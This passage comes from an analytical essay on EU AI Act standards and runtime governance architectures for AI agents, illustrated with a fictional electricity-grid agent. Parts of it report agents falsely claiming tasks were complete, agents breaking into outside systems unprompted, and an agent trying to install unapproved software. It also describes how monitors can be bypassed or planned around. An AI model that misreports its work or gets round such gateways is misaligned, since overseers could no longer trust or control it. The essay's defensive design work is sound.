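Article 17 also requires providers to have a risk management system, but EN 18286 gives only a conditional presumption of conformity with that requirement. The table in the October 2025 draft makes the presumption "subject to use of a risk management system compliant with Article 9". CEN-CENELEC then listed prEN 18228, the standard meant to show how to comply with Article 9, as a working draft, and the Commission does not appear to have cited it by early December 2026. A provider can therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have to show by other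 means that its risk management complies.

Some of prEN 18228 is public because the draft of EN 18286 reproduces its definitions. Under these definitions, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes injury, interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property or the environment. The severity of harm to fundamental rights depends partly on how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied and whether those at risk are children. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty, and organisations usually judge that effect against their own objectives.

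The two definitions can produce different priorities. Suppose the agent's small errors cost the network operator €600,000 a year in contract penalties, and once in 50 years an error kills somebody, which is expected to cost the company €2 million. If risk is measured in money, the fatal error averages €40,000 a year and ranks far below the penalties. Under prEN 18228 it would rank first, because a contract penalty is hardly harm in that standard's sense. ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects for this by requiring a separate assessment of consequences for individuals and society, but the organisation decides how much weight to give the result.

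ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, is also still a draft, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), which shows that work began in August 2023. It could help a company decide which kind of oversight suits a system, but as guidance it would not set requirements that an auditor could test the company against.

Providers cannot count on more time if these documents are late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponed dates for the high-risk duties are fixed regardless of when standards are published. The network agent's provider will have to comply from 2 December 2027, whatever standards exist by then.

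### A certified company with an unsafe agent

Suppose Tarnside, a fictional electricity company, runs 12 AI systems, including an agent it built to manage its network. In March, it obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate after auditors examine the records of 3 of the 12. In September, it allows the agent to disconnect customers without approval, to end overloads sooner. A manager completes and signs the change form, rating the risk as low. Nobody gives the agent a list of customers it must never disconnect. In November, the agent relieves an overload by cutting off a street, and a woman who depends on a ventilator dies.

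The certificate was accurate, because in March Tarnside had a person responsible for AI risk, a procedure for changes and a programme of internal audits, and the sampled records showed staff using them. These arrangements also have some value after the accident. Investigators can see from the signed form who approved the change and why, so they have less reason to start their inquiry with the engineer on duty.

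The certificate provided almost no evidence about the agent. If the auditors chose systems at random, there was only a 25% chance that they looked at the agent, and the dangerous change came six months later. Even an audit in October might have found nothing wrong on paper, because the manager had followed the procedure. A good auditor could have objected that Tarnside's risk process, which the auditor is there to examine, allowed one manager to rate a risk as low without any test. Correcting that might have saved the woman's life.

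EN 18286 would have given Tarnside a more specific duty, if the published text matches the draft on this point. Tarnside built the agent for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer. The draft requires validation before a modified system goes into service, even if the modification is not substantial. A simulated overload on a street with a ventilator patient would have exposed the problem. But Tarnside would have chosen the scenarios itself, and a team that had forgotten such patients when it changed the agent could easily forget them again when it wrote the test. An insurer assessing the agent's safety would have learned more from the list of scenarios than from the certificate.

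## Where a governance architecture would fit

Tarnside had a certificate and a signed change form, but nothing between those documents and the switches checked who lived on the street. A governance architecture would fill that gap. It is a designed arrangement of limits, monitors, human decision points, stopping functions, change controls and records around an AI system.

None of the laws and standards described so far requires a governance architecture by that name, and none certifies one. The phrase has no settled meaning. Sharma and Pursiainen use it for a division of work between people and machines in critical infrastructure, whereas software engineers usually mean the programs that check an agent's commands before they reach its tools. The definition above covers both uses but excludes what several other terms describe, though people easily confuse these with an architecture. The table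 applies each term to the same danger.

| Term | What it is | Applied to the ventilator patient |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A statement of what the organisation allows | "The agent must not disconnect registered patients" |
| Management system | Procedures for deciding, reviewing and correcting | A named person keeps the patient list, and auditors check that she updates it |
| Safety function | A function that prevents or reduces one specific danger | A program blocks any command that would disconnect a listed address |
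| Governance architecture | A designed combination of such functions with human decisions, change control and records | The block, the engineer's approval, the stop control and the log all apply to the same command |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe | The reasons and test results for believing that this arrangement protects the patient |

The architecture lies between the organisation's rules and the AI system, and turns duties into mechanisms. For example, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to reduce the risk to the patient, and the block does so however badly the agent's language model reasons. The architecture also provides much stronger evidence than a written policy, because it can fail a test. If the provider sends 500 forbidden commands to the block in a simulator and 3 get through, an assessor can question that result.

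### The parts and the rules behind them

An architecture needs a list of permitted actions, and software outside the model has to enforce it. Nannini and colleagues point out that a language model may ignore a written instruction not to delete files after reading a malicious message. If the agent's interface has no delete command, the agent can't delete files through that interface, whatever it reads. They would also issue access credentials only for the action about to take place, so the network agent would have no standing access to any switch.

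Risk grading determines what happens to an action on the list. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, sorts actions into four tiers: observe, propose, act and destroy. In the live system, the agent may read data and propose changes without approval, but it needs approval to make a change and may not delete anything. In a test environment, it may do almost everything without approval. Nannini and colleagues want finer grading, based on conditions at the moment of each action, because a rule such as "all payments need approval" treats a trivial payment like a dangerous one.

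At a human decision point, the person should approve one exact command. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to a hash, a short code computed from the command and its details. If the agent changes the command, the hash no longer matches and the approval is void. The approval also expires, so the agent cannot keep it and use it later.

The other parts are independent monitoring, a safe stop, change control, and records. All seven have some basis in existing rules, but those rules leave much of the design open.

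| Part | Nearest existing requirement | What it leaves open for the network agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Article 9 on risk reduction by design, Article 15 on cybersecurity | Whether software outside the model must enforce the list |
| Risk grading before each action | Article 9, for the system as a whole | Whether anyone must grade single actions |
| Human decision points | Article 14, with two reviewers for biometric matches | Which other actions need approval beforehand |
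| Independent monitoring | Articles 26 and 72; IEC 61508 if the monitor is a safety function | Whether any other monitor must use a different model and different data |
| Safe stop | Article 14(4)(e) | How fast the agent must stop, and what happens if the link fails |
| Control of changes | Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | When small changes add up to a substantial one |
| Records | Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Whether to record rejected plans, approvals and stop commands |

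Risk grading has the weakest legal basis. Nannini and colleagues derive it from the requirement in Article 14 that oversight be commensurate with the risks, which is a broad reading of "commensurate". The article refers to the risks of the system, so a provider that sorted actions into three fixed categories before sale could probably comply. Grading by current conditions is still the better design for an electricity network, because opening a given switch may be harmless on a mild night and dangerous in a storm.

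### Four proposals

Four papers from 2026 propose ways to build some or all of these parts. They differ mainly in when the control takes effect.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, place it immediately before each action. A "policy engine" outside the agent receives the proposed action and estimates, for each of the organisation's policies, the probability that the action would violate it. The estimate can depend on the agent's identity, the action itself, the path of steps the agent has already taken, and a shared record of what other agents have done. If π₁ to πₙ are the estimates for n policies, the engine combines them into a single score:

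v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Depending on the score, the engine lets the action pass, blocks it, or "steers" the agent, for instance by asking a person for approval.

The path an agent takes matters because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm in sequence. An agent may be allowed to read confidential data and to send emails, but sending an email after reading the data could leak it. This is less of a problem in an electricity network, where a monitor can measure the present load on every line no matter how it came about. But those measurements would not show whether anyone had checked the forecast behind a switching plan, so enforcing a rule about that would require examining the path.

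The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same doubt about a sensor, the score is 0.75, although the true probability may be only 0.5. Small estimates also accumulate. If 20 policies each return 0.03, the score is about 0.46, which might block an action even though every individual estimate is low. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this accumulation, and also that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against real violations, so any threshold is a matter of judgement. They expect most policies to be plain yes-or-no rules, which would be easier to verify.

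Baum and colleagues want a person to exercise control before and after the agent's work. The person first writes a "normative agenda", which states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand back control. Afterwards, the person looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week turns away mostly students. The network agent could go wrong in the same way. If it always relieves an overload by disconnecting the street with the lowest compensation costs, one poor district may suffer most of the power cuts, and checking single actions would not reveal this because each choice may look sensible.

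Sharma and Pursiainen propose different kinds of human control for different functions. Besides the automatic stabilisation and prior approval described earlier, they propose that humans supervise steady operation, with a right to intervene, and take command in a crisis, when conditions may be unlike anything in the training data. They recognise that stress and information overload also impair people in a crisis. However, their paper doesn't specify who declares a crisis, and the agent could do a lot of damage before anyone does.

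Nannini and colleagues start earliest, with twelve steps for the provider. The provider first decides how many AI systems the product contains, since an agent with three specialist sub-agents could count as one system or four. It then obtains the documentation for the underlying model, classifies the system, sets up quality and risk management, and governs the data. Next it designs oversight and logging, restricts the agent's privileges, and checks which other laws apply. The last steps are conformity assessment and monitoring for drift.

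| Proposal | Method | Evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues | Check each action against the path so far | Formal argument and a description of software from two authors' company | Uncalibrated scores; the engine is a single point of failure |
| Sharma and Pursiainen | Match the form of oversight to the function | Literature review | No rule for switching between forms |
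| Baum and colleagues | Set limits beforehand, inspect and revise | Philosophical argument | Covers one human principal, not an institution or several agents negotiating |
| Nannini and colleagues | Work through twelve compliance steps | Analysis of the Act and draft standards | Leaves several engineering problems unsolved |

None of the four papers reports an experiment, so a provider can get design ideas from them but no evidence that an agent causes fewer accidents inside such an architecture. The limit on Baum and colleagues' account matters here because the principal in the network case is a company. They recommend deferring deployment of systems that nobody can oversee in this way, which seems right for an agent that can cut off a district.

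The papers can complement each other. A provider could use Nannini and colleagues' steps to find out what it has to prove, and use a policy engine to enforce the limits that Baum and colleagues want the operator to write.

### One night on the network

Suppose the network operator has built such an architecture. The agent may operate 12 named switches and cannot change relay settings. Every command passes through a gateway, which is a conventional program running near the equipment. The gateway checks each command against the list of permitted actions and calculates its electrical effects. An engineer must approve any command that disconnects customers.

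At 22:40, a line reaches 85% of its rating. The agent proposes to connect a second line and move part of the load to it. The gateway finds that both switches are on the list, that nobody loses power and that the agent could safely stop after each step. It lets the commands pass without alerting the engineer, so that she can focus on the decisions that need her attention. She will see these commands only if they turn up in her weekly sample.

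At 01:30, a transformer has reached 96°C and is heating by half a degree a minute. At that rate, it will reach its 110°C limit in 28 minutes. The agent proposes to disconnect a street. A power cut can kill, so the gateway treats the action as irreversible.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a suitable safeguard for such cases. The agent may plan the action but has no authority to carry it out. Separate authoritative sources must first confirm each precondition, and each confirmation applies only to the declared action. Here, the customer register has to confirm that no ventilator patient lives on the street. It lists one, so the gateway refuses. The agent then proposes a second street, where the register lists no ventilator patient. The engineer sees the reason, the exact switch and a simulation of the result, and she approves the command at 01:38, with 20 minutes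 to spare.

This safeguard depends on the register being up to date. A patient who came home from hospital yesterday may not be on it, and the confirmation would then be authentic but wrong. Refusing can also be unsafe, because if nobody approves a plan by 01:58, the protective relay will disconnect the transformer and every street it supplies, including the patient's. The operator therefore needs a second engineer on call for requests that go unanswered.

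The gateway also needs a rule for an agent that keeps submitting variants of a refused plan. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses a "circuit breaker" that hands the problem to a person after repeated refusals. Nannini and colleagues recommend holding back only the steps that depend on the refused plan, and checking those against fresh measurements before they go ahead.

At 03:05, the link to the control room fails while the agent is halfway through another transfer. It has connected the new line but not yet disconnected the old one. The gateway still works, so it lets the agent complete the transfer and then accepts no new sequence. A request for approval is also pending. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a design in which such a request survives a restart and waits until a person responds. On a network, the request should expire instead, because a plan from 03:00 may be dangerous by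 05:00.

Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking all actions the only acceptable default when the policy engine is unavailable and regulation requires guarantees. This is clearly right for an agent that writes emails, since failing to send one rarely causes harm. On the network, blocking only postpones the problem until demand changes. If demand starts to rise at 05:30, the control room has less than two and a half hours to restore the link or get a technician to the substation. Meanwhile, the relays continue to protect the lines.

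At 04:20, with the link restored, the agent finds a free forecasting package online and tries to install it. The gateway has no command for installing software, so it blocks the installation and files a proposal for the day shift. Kaptein and colleagues suggest also comparing a hash of the agent's current definition, including its tools, with the registered one. But their engine does this at the start of each task, so if the agent's task runs from 22:00 to 06:00, a change at 04:20 could go undetected for 100 minutes. The gateway should therefore repeat the comparison before every switching command.

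Neither check helps if the agent can run its own code on a computer with access to the switches, because it might then bypass the gateway. Kaptein and colleagues admit that they assume the agent's environment enforces interception and have not proven it. The operator has to make that assumption true by preventing the agent from running code in the part of the network that can reach the switches.

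The day shift may find the package useful. The provider may not need a supplier agreement under Article 25(4), which exempts tools that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The package's developers would then not have to give the provider any information or help. The provider would have to test the package without their help and decide whether adding it is a substantial modification.

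By morning, the operator needs a reliable account of the night. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes receipts that both the agent and the checking service sign, so that others can later verify each decision. A signature shows who issued a receipt but not whether it is true, and Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The record of each switch's position should therefore come from a sensor in the substation. The record must also be quick to read, because EU cybersecurity law would give the energy company 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning if the broken link turned out to be a serious cyberattack.

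### Openings in the law

For now, an architecture fits into the AI Act only as a way to meet other requirements. Article 11 requires technical documentation showing that a high-risk system complies, and the provider can describe the gateway and its test results there. It can also list the same mechanisms as risk measures under Article 9. These duties will not bind the network agent's provider until December 2027, but it has to make most of the design decisions before then. The Commission has to draw up a simplified form that smaller companies can use. If the form covers which oversight measures exist but not how well they performed, a small vendor may only have to tick a few boxes to document its architecture.

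It is less clear who may write the limits. Baum and colleagues expect the deployer to write them, but leave open whether doing so could make the deployer a provider under Article 25. The network operator needs to know because it may have to update its list of patients every week. The provider can avoid most of the problem by assessing a range of settings in advance, such as any patient list and any approval threshold below a stated load. The original assessment would then cover the operator's changes.

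New standards could eventually cover how the parts of a governance architecture work together. Under the amended Article 40(2), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission must request standards "without undue delay" that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. A committee could use such a standard to specify how a lift's limits, monitor and stop control interact, so that the manufacturer has to test them only once. The amendment sets no date and does not mention architectures. The network agent's provider would also gain little from it, because no product law in Annex I applies to the agent.

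The Commission has more freedom with the machinery acts due by 2 August 2028, because it writes them itself. It could use them to connect the existing rules on movement limits and remote supervision by requiring a robot that leaves its permitted area to stop, alert the supervisor and save its records. Its mandate, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, does not require it to do so.

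Transport law comes closest to requiring a review of an architecture as a whole. The safety case for a car approved only for dry weather, for example, has to cover how the car detects rain, when it hands over control or stops, and what happens if the rain sensor fails. An assessor who reviews that safety case is in effect reviewing how the parts work together, although the approval is for the vehicle, not the architecture. The AI Act does not require a safety case for the network agent, but the provider could write one and include it in the technical documentation.

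### Objections

Each of the seven parts already has some legal basis, and Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how their measures for different requirements interact. This is a fairly persuasive argument against a new law, but the parts still need to be designed together, because parts that each pass their own test can combine badly. Suppose the engineer approves a command at 01:38 and presses the stop button at 01:39, before the agent has carried it out. At 01:42 she restarts the agent to deal with something else, and it executes the old command because the approval is still valid. The approval, the stop control and the log have all worked as specified. Testing each part separately would not have revealed that the design lacked a rule that a stop cancels every pending approval.

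Others will suspect that an architecture is just more paperwork. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre". They think their framework makes the pretence easier to recognise but does not prevent it. A practical way to test a part of the architecture is to remove it and see what changes. If the provider switches off the gateway in a simulator and the agent's forbidden commands now reach the switches, the gateway had been blocking them. If removing a quarterly oversight report changes no decision, the report was probably paperwork. An assessor should therefore ask for the results of such tests before reading the diagrams.

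The monitor also needs assurance, since a gateway that an attacker has taken over could approve anything. Even a gateway simple enough for engineers to verify adds a new way to fail. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is out of service for almost nine hours a year, and the agent must not switch anything during those hours. This is acceptable only if the operator can run the network that long without the agent. A gateway may also receive less information than its designers intended. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) relies on seven points at which outside software can intervene in an agent's work, and acknowledges that most of the protection disappears if the agent's own software exposes only one of them.

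The hardest objection to answer is that fixed designs become outdated. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not work out how the checks operate and plan around them. In March 2026 they called this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. It looks weaker now that agents have broken into outside computer systems without being instructed to. An architecture that relies on scoring an agent's behaviour may therefore need replacing with each new generation of models.

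Some parts of the architecture need updating more often than others. The temperature at which a transformer fails does not depend on the agent's capabilities, so a limit based on it can stay in place for decades. The patient list can be out of date within a day, and the risk grades need a review whenever the agent gets a new model or tool. A standard could therefore specify what each part must achieve and how often the provider must retest it, without prescribing the technology. The provider could then plan routine updates as predetermined changes.
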